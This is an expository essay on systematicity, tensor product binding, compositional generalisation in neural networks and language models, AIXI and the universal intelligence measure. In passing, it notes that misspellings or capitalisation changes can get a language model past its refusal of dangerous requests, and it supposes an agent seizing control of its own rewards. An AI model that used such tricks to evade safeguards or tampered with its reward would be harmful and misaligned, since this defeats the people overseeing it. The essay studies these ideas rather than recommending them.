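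A critic can still reject the idealisation, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rely more on systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could have such gaps, but native speakers never do. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, or that it is raining.

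Structured representations explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought consists of parts for John, loving and the girl, plus a way of arranging them, then anyone who can think it already has everything needed for the second. The parts must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call compositionality. Idioms are the exception, since knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kick the bucket". Reasoning follows the same pattern. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store".

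The final premise concerns the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn examine, in which each node stands for a concept or a whole thought. A node for "John loves the girl" shares no parts with a node for "the girl loves John", so an engineer could include one without the other. The architecture therefore permits a mind that can think "seventy-four unrelated thoughts" and nothing else. Because such minds don't occur, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a network of this kind at the level where it represents the world. They don't object to networks as an account of how neurons carry out symbolic processes.

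### Why a network can hardly refute the argument

That concession protects the argument from almost any counterexample. A network that can't combine concepts confirms the argument. If a network can combine them, a defender may say that it implements a symbolic system and count it as confirmation too.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, finds a related fault in the reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network with one node per concept cannot represent structure, then add that spreading each concept over many units changes nothing. If that were right, no network could combine concepts, yet everyone agrees that a network running a symbolic program could. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life could not arise on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, replies that the proof covers all the others, even though whatever exempts the Earth may exempt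 other planets too. Chalmers also considers reading the argument as one about non-symbolic systems in general, which would exempt networks that run symbolic programs. But that version assumes the point in dispute, that only systems with symbolic parts can combine concepts.

*On being systematically connectionist* reports that after five years of proposed counterexamples, no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that any of these models explained systematicity non-symbolically. The models may not have been good enough, or perhaps no model could have been good enough.

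In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin demanded more: a theory must explain why minds have to be systematic, not just show that a network can be. An engineer could as easily wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. The question is whether systems of the right kind reliably become systematic as they develop, and nobody yet had a theory of development that could answer it. The demand also causes trouble for symbolic systems. A programmer can write a grammar in which "John" may only be a subject, which gives a symbolic system the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say never occurs.

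The argument is still testable, because Fodor and Pylyshyn give a criterion. In a symbolic system, whenever a complex representation occurs, its parts occur too. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". A network that combined concepts without meeting this condition would be a counterexample.

### Binding by tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) offers a candidate method for representing symbolic structures in a neural network, which grew out of a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method treats a structure as a set of roles and their fillers. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient, the one who is loved. Each role and each filler is a vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of a group of units in the network.

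Suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). The network binds a filler to a role by taking their outer product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Each binding here produces a two-by-two grid, and the network then adds the grids.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ agent | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
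| Mary ⊗ patient | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |

The sum stores who loves whom. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but gives a different grid, with rows (3, −1) and (4, 2).

To recover the agent, the network needs an unbinding vector *u* that gives 1 when multiplied by the agent role and 0 when multiplied by the patient role. (Multiplying two vectors here means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.) The vector (½, ½) works, because 1·½ + 1·½ = 1 and 1·½ − 1·½ = 0. Multiplying each row of the sum by *u* gives 3·½ + 1·½ = 2 and 4·½ − 2·½ = 1. The answer is (2, 1), which is John. In general,

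(John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient) *u* = John (agent · *u*) + Mary (patient · *u*) = John.

The same procedure with (½, −½) returns Mary.

Smolensky proves that recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, and the agent and patient already use both, so "loves" cannot have one. If the verb had the role (1, 0), which is half the agent role plus half the patient role, a query for the agent would return John plus half of the vector for loving. Longer role vectors or a separate grid for each verb would solve this problem. A whole structure can also fill a role in a larger one, as in "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", although the number of units needed grows with each level of nesting.

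### Implementation or a different architecture

Guarini (1996) argues in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that the tensor product network does not implement a symbolic system. On Guarini's definition, a lower-level account implements a higher-level one only if the higher level is a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does, as a Pascal program is for the machine code that runs it. A symbolic system works on parts that are present in its expressions. In the worked example, John's vector (2, 1) does not appear in the grid of 3, 1, 4 and −2. The network can compute the vector from the grid, but this is unlike picking a word out of a sentence.

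Smolensky has a more practical reason for wanting a network that doesn't merely implement a symbolic system. Such an implementation might be faster and survive more hardware faults, but it would be just as brittle as the symbolic system. He thinks symbolic descriptions of what a network represents are often useful, but that the processing itself should satisfy many soft constraints in parallel.

Fodor and McLaughlin object that a vector has no unique parts. Infinitely many pairs of grids add up to the one above, so they see no reason to count John and Mary as its parts. Guarini replies that the network's wiring determines the parts, just as it does in a symbolic system. Readers divide the marks "Jack loves Jill" into three words, rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", only because they know how to use the spaces. This reply seems right, because neither a string nor a vector has privileged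 parts without a mechanism that uses them. Fodor still argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution fails.

A harder problem is that a network might have to unbind the parts of a sentence before it can do anything with them. Chalmers accepts that such a network would essentially be implementing a symbolic system. To show that a network can avoid this step, Chalmers trained one to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. With five words for each position, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned from 75 examples to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version without extracting the words. It then transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly.

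The result is a small counterexample to the claim that a network can use structure only if the parts are explicit. Every sentence had the same form, the second network trained on more than half of the possible sentences, and the first had already learned to encode all 250, including those in the test. Chalmers presents the result as a proof that such networks can exist, not as a model of how people learn.

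Tensor products are therefore not symbolic representations by Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion. A network that uses them might still be running a symbolic algorithm. Whether it is depends on how it processes information as well as how it stores it, and finding out requires a causal test.

### Experiments on trained networks

Designing a network to combine concepts is easier than getting it to learn to do so. Phillips and Halford compared networks with psychological data that strongly supported the kind of structure-based generalisation that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. Two widely used types of network generalised less than people did, but networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation.

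In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can combine familiar words in new ways. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice and walk left" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best ones got over 99% of the rest right. They then held back every compound command containing "jump", so that the networks saw "jump" only by itself, along with plenty of commands such as "walk twice". The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right, whereas a person who learns a new verb can immediately understand what it means to do it twice. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 20% right.

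In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer but changed the training. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning from examples. Ordinary training fits one function, *y* = *f*(*x*), to one set of examples. In meta-learning, each problem *k* comes with its own small set of study examples *D*ₖ, and the network learns to compute *y* = *f*(*x*, *D*ₖ). The made-up words change meaning from one problem to the next, so memorising their meanings doesn't help. To do well, the network must infer the meanings from the study examples and combine them correctly.

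The researchers gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 study examples that paired nonsense words with rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation, such as repeating a colour three times. People gave the correct answer under the rules about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the network also made some of the same kinds of mistake. On SCAN, the network learned to use a new word in compound commands with an error rate below 1%, but it still failed when the commands called for longer sequences than it had practised.

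These results refute the claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine concepts in new ways. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that meta-learning systems manage such tasks only in a very narrow setting, if at all, and that no neural network has yet learned to combine concepts as systematically as people do. The failure on longer sequences supports part of this criticism. However, people also break the rules about a fifth of the time, so a model of a human mind should not have to follow them perfectly.

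### Composition in language models

Large language models learn from far more varied text, and they routinely combine concepts. Griffiths and colleagues mention one that proved in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have occurred in its training data. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

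Researchers have also found mechanisms inside these models that resemble symbol processing. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how models continue patterns such as A-B-A when the examples use arbitrary words. It describes three stages, each carried out by different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in early layers convert the words into something like variables, based on which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and later heads retrieve the word it stands for. This is close to the variable binding that Smolensky built by hand, but here it emerged through training.

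Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar finding. Researchers can give a model a handful of examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and extract a pattern of activity called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity in a new context makes the model produce opposites without being instructed to. The vector acts like a symbol for an operation, since it has the same effect in different contexts.

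Other mechanisms are more fragile. One well-studied circuit lets a model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but small changes in the syntax break it. Griffiths and colleagues also note that misspellings or changes of capitalisation can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, and that image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. These findings date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. People share some of the failures. For example, both they and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

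### Symbols for the problem and networks for the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that composition is no longer good evidence that human minds process symbols. For decades, the argument ran from what people can do to the machinery they must have. Neural networks can now do much the same things, so anyone who thinks that the mind works by symbolic algorithms needs new evidence, or needs to show that the networks are implementing such algorithms. On their view, symbols keep their role at Marr's computational level, but networks are the better guide to the algorithmic one. (Lake, who ran the SCAN and meta-learning experiments, is one of the five authors.)

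This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They inferred symbolic machinery because they knew of no other mechanism that could produce pervasive systematicity, and that inference loses its force once another mechanism is found. But finding one does not show that people use it. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that little text are much less capable. Models may therefore learn to combine concepts in a quite different way from people.

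Fodor and McLaughlin's question about necessity also remains in a new form. A transformer's design does not guarantee that it will be systematic, since the same type of network can fail or succeed depending on its training. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that training on data from symbolic systems such as human language makes a network systematic. If so, part of the explanation lies in the structure of that data, not in the network. A defender of symbols can fairly ask where that structure came from, since human languages came from human minds and the languages themselves do not explain how those minds were able to invent them.

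### Required, derived or observed

Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as an observed feature of minds and explain it by structured representations. Some critics deny that minds are systematic. McLaughlin (2009) defends the claim by trying to define systematicity more clearly, so that anyone who proposes an alternative to symbols has to account for it.

If a theory instead required composition by definition, the SCAN and meta-learning experiments would show only which networks the theory covers. The theory would also need a threshold, because composition comes in degrees. The recurrent networks, for example, could combine familiar words in new commands but failed with a word they had only seen alone. The threshold would determine whether that ability is enough, and a strict one might exclude people who lose track of a long sentence.

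Deriving composition from something else would be more informative. Smolensky's architecture does this in a limited way. Guarini points out that a network with vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the three grammatical roles must be able to represent all four combinations of who loves whom. But an engineer chose that design for this purpose. A theory of minds in general would have to derive composition from what an agent can do.

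Thane Ruthenis attempts this in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, while warning that much of the essay is probably wrong. Ruthenis argues that nobody can predict a human society by tracking every particle in it, so an efficient agent has to describe the world at many levels. Animals, stars and governments all follow different rules, new levels keep turning up, and there is almost no limit on what their rules might be. A general agent must therefore be able to represent any environment that mathematics can describe. Ruthenis adds that an agent can define new concepts only in terms of old ones, so it must start with some built-in concepts, or mental primitives. These must be functionally complete, meaning that combinations of them can define anything.

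The essay's example of a complete set is the NAND gate, a logical operation whose output is false only when both inputs are true. Feeding it the same input twice gives "not", and combining gates gives every other logical operation on true and false values. "Either but not both" takes four gates. With only this fixed set, some patterns would need millions of gates, so Ruthenis adds a second mechanism, which packs a complicated combination into a single new concept and discards its internal details.

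The weak step is the claim that new concepts are always defined in terms of old ones. A neural network can acquire a concept by adjusting its weights in response to examples, without assembling a definition. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves acknowledge that networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that the claim is controversial, and suggests that it applies to planning but not to recognising patterns in raw data. Even with that restriction, the claim comes close to assuming that thought is compositional, which the argument was supposed to prove. The demand for completeness is also too strong, because a general agent has to cope with the environments it might meet, and these need not include everything that mathematics can describe. Ruthenis would also like a more concrete definition of a mental primitive, and without one nobody can check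 whether a given network has a complete set.

A more modest derivation could start from limited memory. An agent that knows 1,000 people and 100 relations can face 100 million different facts of the form "John loves Mary". Storing a separate response to each would take one entry per fact, whereas storing the people and relations takes 1,100 entries, plus some way of combining them. If the agent must deal correctly with nearly all of these facts after meeting only a few, it has to reuse what it has learned about the parts. This makes some form of composition likely in any capable agent with a small memory and a varied world. But the argument doesn't favour symbols over tensor products or whatever a transformer learns, since all of them reuse parts. It also doesn't apply to agents in a simple enough world, where Ruthenis agrees that a lookup table can suffice.

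### Animals and the lookup table

Many animals may live in such a world in some respects. Fodor and Pylyshyn nevertheless think that animal thought is probably systematic too. If it weren't, they say, we would often find animals that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but can never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They allow for exceptions where a particular shape or sound matters to survival. For example, an animal might respond to a predator's outline as a single unit, without representing its parts.

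They offer this as an empirical claim, and it should remain one. A theory that required composition would imply that an animal that failed the test with squares and triangles had no mind, however well it learned, remembered or found its way home. This would be so even if the animal felt pain, which has no obvious connection with telling "larger than" from "smaller than". A theory only about reasoning could accept that result, but a theory of minds in general would be incomplete if it left such an animal out.

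The delivery robot's lookup table is harder to classify, because it behaves as systematically as the network that filled it in but stores each answer separately, like a phrase book. It has a row for every arrangement of the floor, so wherever it lists an action for a robot west of the parcel, it also lists one for a robot east of it. But anyone could erase one row without affecting the other answers, whereas changing a weight in the network would usually alter its answers for many arrangements. Chalmers tested the passive-making network on new sentences because a network that had memorised all 125 sentences might have been working like a table.

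Whether the table meets a composition requirement therefore depends on how the theory defines it. If a system must handle every recombination of familiar parts, the table qualifies on a floor of 25 squares. If a system must use the parts to produce its answer, the table fails and the planner passes, and someone would have to examine the network to learn whether it passes.

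## AIXI and intelligence defined by behaviour

A theory can ignore how a system produces its answers and look only at what the system does. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, in a mathematical framework that describes agents only by their policies. Hutter and Shane Legg later used the same framework to score every policy for intelligence.

### Agents as policies

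Legg and Hutter (2007) say in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. At step *t*, the agent sends an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a percept *e*ₜ made up of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ from 0 to 1. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and the environment μ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. None of these terms describes how the agent works, so it could be a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pressing buttons.

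The delivery robot fits this format. It has six actions, its observation is the description of the floor, and its engineers might reward it for putting the parcel down at the door. If they rewarded it for hiding the parcel instead, the environment would be different even though the floor was the same.

This leaves the implementation relation thin. Someone has to decide where the agent ends, which physical events count as actions and percepts, and what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe does not define rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would include a goal system to interpret events and assign rewards. This system would be separate from the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever.

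### Kolmogorov complexity

An agent that might face any environment needs some idea of which ones to expect. Hutter's answer is to expect simple ones, and to measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string:

K(*x*) = min {ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x*}

Here *U* is the reference machine, a fixed general-purpose computer, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program *p*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For most strings of that length, no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. Legg and Hutter extend the idea to environments by numbering all the computable ones, whose probabilities a program can calculate, and defining each environment's complexity as the complexity of its number.

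An environment with complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. No program can compute K exactly for every string, but a program can approximate it. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other.

### The AIXI equation

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the two formulas that combine into AIXI's rule for choosing an action. In the version below, *m* is the last step the agent takes into account, and the brackets after each "max" or Σ show what it ranges over.

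*a*ₜ = arg max(*a*ₜ) Σ(*e*ₜ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*p* : *U*(*p*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *e*₁…*e*ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

It is easiest to read from right to left.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) | The weight of a program *p* that might be the environment. Shorter programs weigh more. |
| Σ(*p* : …) | Adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ with the percepts *e*₁…*e*ₘ. A program that contradicts what has already happened drops out. |
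| [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] | The total reward from now until step *m* in one possible future. |
| Σ(*e*ₜ), …, Σ(*e*ₘ) | Combine the possible percepts at each step, weighted by how probable the surviving programs make them. |
| max(*a*ₜ₊₁), …, max(*a*ₘ) | Assume that the agent will choose its later actions as well as possible. |
| arg max(*a*ₜ) | Picks the present action with the highest total. |

Suppose two programs fit everything the delivery robot has observed. The square to the north is safe in the first program, which is 10 bits long, but the robot gets stuck there in the second, which is 13 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the result.) The shorter program weighs 2³ = 8 times as much, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If going north gives a reward of 1 when the square is safe and 0 when it isn't, the expected reward is about 0.89,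 which is higher than the 0.8 from a safe detour.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and gives you each note if you say "yes" but keeps it if you say "no". By the thirteenth note, the intelligent answer is "yes", even if he secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives that answer.

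### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter's measure of a policy uses the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

*V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, provided it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

Take a toy world with only three environments and two policies, A and B.

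| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525, and B scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4875. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A ranks as more intelligent because it excels in the simplest one, which has the largest weight.

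The full measure can't be computed, but Legg and Hutter can still reason about how some agents would rank. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in almost all the others. A crude learner would score higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation and repeating that action 90% of the time. An agent that also took its previous action into account would do better still, since in some very simple environments the only way to get any reward is to alternate between two actions.

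*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments and still get a finite total. But it means the score barely reflects how well an agent does in surroundings as complicated as those in which people and animals live.

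### The choice of reference machine

If the complexities of environments 1 and 3 are swapped, so that environment 3 has K = 1 and environment 1 has K = 3, A's score falls to 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625, and B's rises to 0.0375 + 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.7125. The policies and environments are the same as before. Changing the reference machine can swap the complexities in this way, because a programmer can design a machine with a very short code for any environment. Two bits are a tiny fraction of K when K is in the thousands, but they still change a weight by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse the ranking in this example.

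*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the right choice of reference machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI itself can go badly wrong. For any policy that a program can compute, such as "do nothing", one can choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves like the normal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees any evidence against this environment, so the environment keeps its weight, and AIXI continues to follow the policy unless its expected reward falls close to zero.

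Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With the wrong prior, AIXI would predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, fewer than it would get by guessing. The measure also depends on the choice of machine. Any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine, and an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

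The obvious reply is to use a simple, natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting how many states and symbols it has, and expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents on environments sampled from the programs of one simple machine. The results were sensible and changed little when they modified the machine slightly. They note that this is one data point, though it was also the first machine they tried.

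A stricter version would require short programs for translating between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that requiring short translations would not rule out dogmatic machines. If the dogma holds whenever the agent expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction also takes few extra bits if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they imitate each other, but no stable average exists.

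AIXI keeps its initial bias because it explores too little to discover that the bias is wrong, so another reply is to change the agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Otherwise, it predicts from its history how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. For any margin, however small, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its expected future reward eventually stays within that margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses about its future rewards include the true one. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below a quarter of the maximum reward in every computable environment.

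This is an improvement, since the guarantee does not depend on how much weight the true hypothesis starts with. But the guarantee concerns only the long run, and it compares the agent's future with the best possible future from wherever the agent has ended up. If exploring leads the agent into a situation where every policy earns nothing, the agent counts as optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter raised this objection against an earlier exploring agent.

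### Three systems and one score

To compare the three delivery controllers, we have to fix their inputs and outputs and consider every environment that uses those inputs and outputs. The network and the lookup table have the same policy, so they get the same score on every reference machine. The planner's score differs only because the network makes mistakes on some floors. All three would probably score poorly, for the same reason as Deep Blue. In an environment where "north" moves the robot south, none of them would learn to compensate, though the crude learner might.

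Legg and Hutter discuss Block's conversation machine and reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it works. Leike and Hutter prove that a table can score as close to AIXI as one likes if rewards count for less the later they come. The table stores AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps, for a large enough *k*, and then does the same thing forever. A high score alone therefore cannot prove that an agent uses an internal procedure such as search. The proof would need a further premise, such as limited memory.

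Every policy gets a score, so the theory excludes nothing that has inputs and outputs. A stone can count as an agent that always sends the same action. Its score is above zero, because some environments pay out whatever the agent does. Concept composition is not required either, and nor is a world model. AIXI has one, in its weighted list of programs, and so did every other agent with an established proof of optimality in this setting until Kim and Lee's, which never simulates its environment. (Other proofs hold that a capable agent's policy reveals a world model even if nobody built one in.)

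Legg and Hutter's measure is a definition, so observing an agent can't refute it. They do say it would be a remarkable discovery if someone proved an upper limit on the scores of feasible machines and people scored above it, because something in human minds would then be beyond computation.

### Agents and devices

If a theory gives stones a score, it needs a way to exclude them to be a theory of minds. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) offers one based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of stances, which is summarised in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires.

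Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. *D* is the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device, averaged over many rules that map inputs directly to actions. *G* is their probability if it is an agent, averaged over possible goals, on the assumption that the agent usually takes a best action for its goal and sometimes makes mistakes. Giving the two descriptions equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule yields

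P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last action and what was directly in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device (−ln *D*) | Agent (−ln *G*) | Better description |
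|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent description over the device description by about 940 to 1. When a triangle switched to a different balloon halfway, the device description fit better at first. The agent description fit better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal.

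Their informal examples are a stone, a thermostat and the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. A stone's curved path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

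The lookup table passes the test for the same reason. Describing it mechanically means listing all its rows, whereas describing it as trying to deliver the parcel takes a few words. Because the test uses only behaviour, it cannot distinguish the table from the network. It excludes stones and wall-followers, but not lookup tables, which Block wanted to exclude.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device also depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that runs a short planning program, so the device description would never be longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. They intend the result to be a matter of degree and relative to the observer, and it is.

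In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that a good fit to past behaviour does not explain why the fit should continue in new situations. jbkjr agrees that predicting behaviour in new situations requires assumptions about the system's mechanism. The lookup table supports Shah's objection, because it stops looking like an agent as soon as the floor gets bigger.

### Computing limits

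Legg and Hutter also leave resources out of their definition of intelligence. They cite Newell and Simon among those whose definitions include limits on speed and complexity, and consider such limits either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it helps less with a theory of minds, because a mind without resource limits would need nothing more compact than a lookup table.

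Hutter's set-up also ignores how long the agent takes to compute, because the environment waits for it. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, observe that the agent cannot tell whether a percept took a second or a billion years, and an agent that learns to choose the same action faster scores no higher. In their alternative, the agent and the environment both act at every tick of a shared clock, so an agent has to output something even while it is still computing. The table might do better there than the planner, which has to search before it acts.

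*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes work-bounded agents. AIXI ignores how much computation it uses, so it has no reason to work something out once and keep the result. For a work-bounded agent, reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs all count as work, and building something reusable can be worth the work because it helps with later decisions. Work-bounded agents are a more promising starting point for deriving features such as composition, although their definition is less simple than AIXI's.

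### An agent inside its environment

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game's world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same separation by treating the environment as a machine that receives actions on one tape and writes percepts on another. Real agents, however, are made of the same material as their surroundings. If the delivery robot's computer stood on one of the 25 squares, the robot could drop the parcel on it and change its own policy. No program on AIXI's list describes such an accident because each describes only how percepts follow from actions.

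The most direct repair is to predict actions and percepts together, as the output of a single process. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, and show that it can fail even in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never become reliable. But Wyeth and Hutter had to choose those actions adversarially, and do not know whether joint AIXI would ever take them. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. Whether this works for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

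They think more highly of a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI. With the oracle, the agent and its environment are at the same level of computability. A program can also approach the oracle's answers step by step, and nobody has shown that this much is possible for ordinary AIXI. But this version still assumes unlimited computation.

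*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on both ideas. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's own actions as well as everything else, so an agent can learn about others by observing itself. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Classical game theory recommends betrayal. An agent that predicts its own actions treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will do, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple universes favours this kind of reasoning, because one short program can describe several similar agents.

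Their work answers, at least for prediction, the objection that AIXI stands outside its world. It still depends on a reference machine, because "simple" means having a short program on some particular machine. The agents also use a reflective oracle and maximise one quantity. Richard Ngo disputes the assumption of a single maximised quantity in theories of mind generally.

### Software and the hardware that interprets it

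In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) traces the trouble with reference machines to a more basic problem, which is that what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same string of bits can be a planner on one machine and gibberish on another. Theories such as AIXI treat the mind as software that interacts with the world through an interpreter, and Bennett calls this view computational dualism. If complexity depends on the interpreter, claims about intelligence that rest on complexity are subjective. This is close to Leike and Hutter's conclusion, but Bennett takes it as a reason to include the body in the theory instead of looking for a better reference machine.

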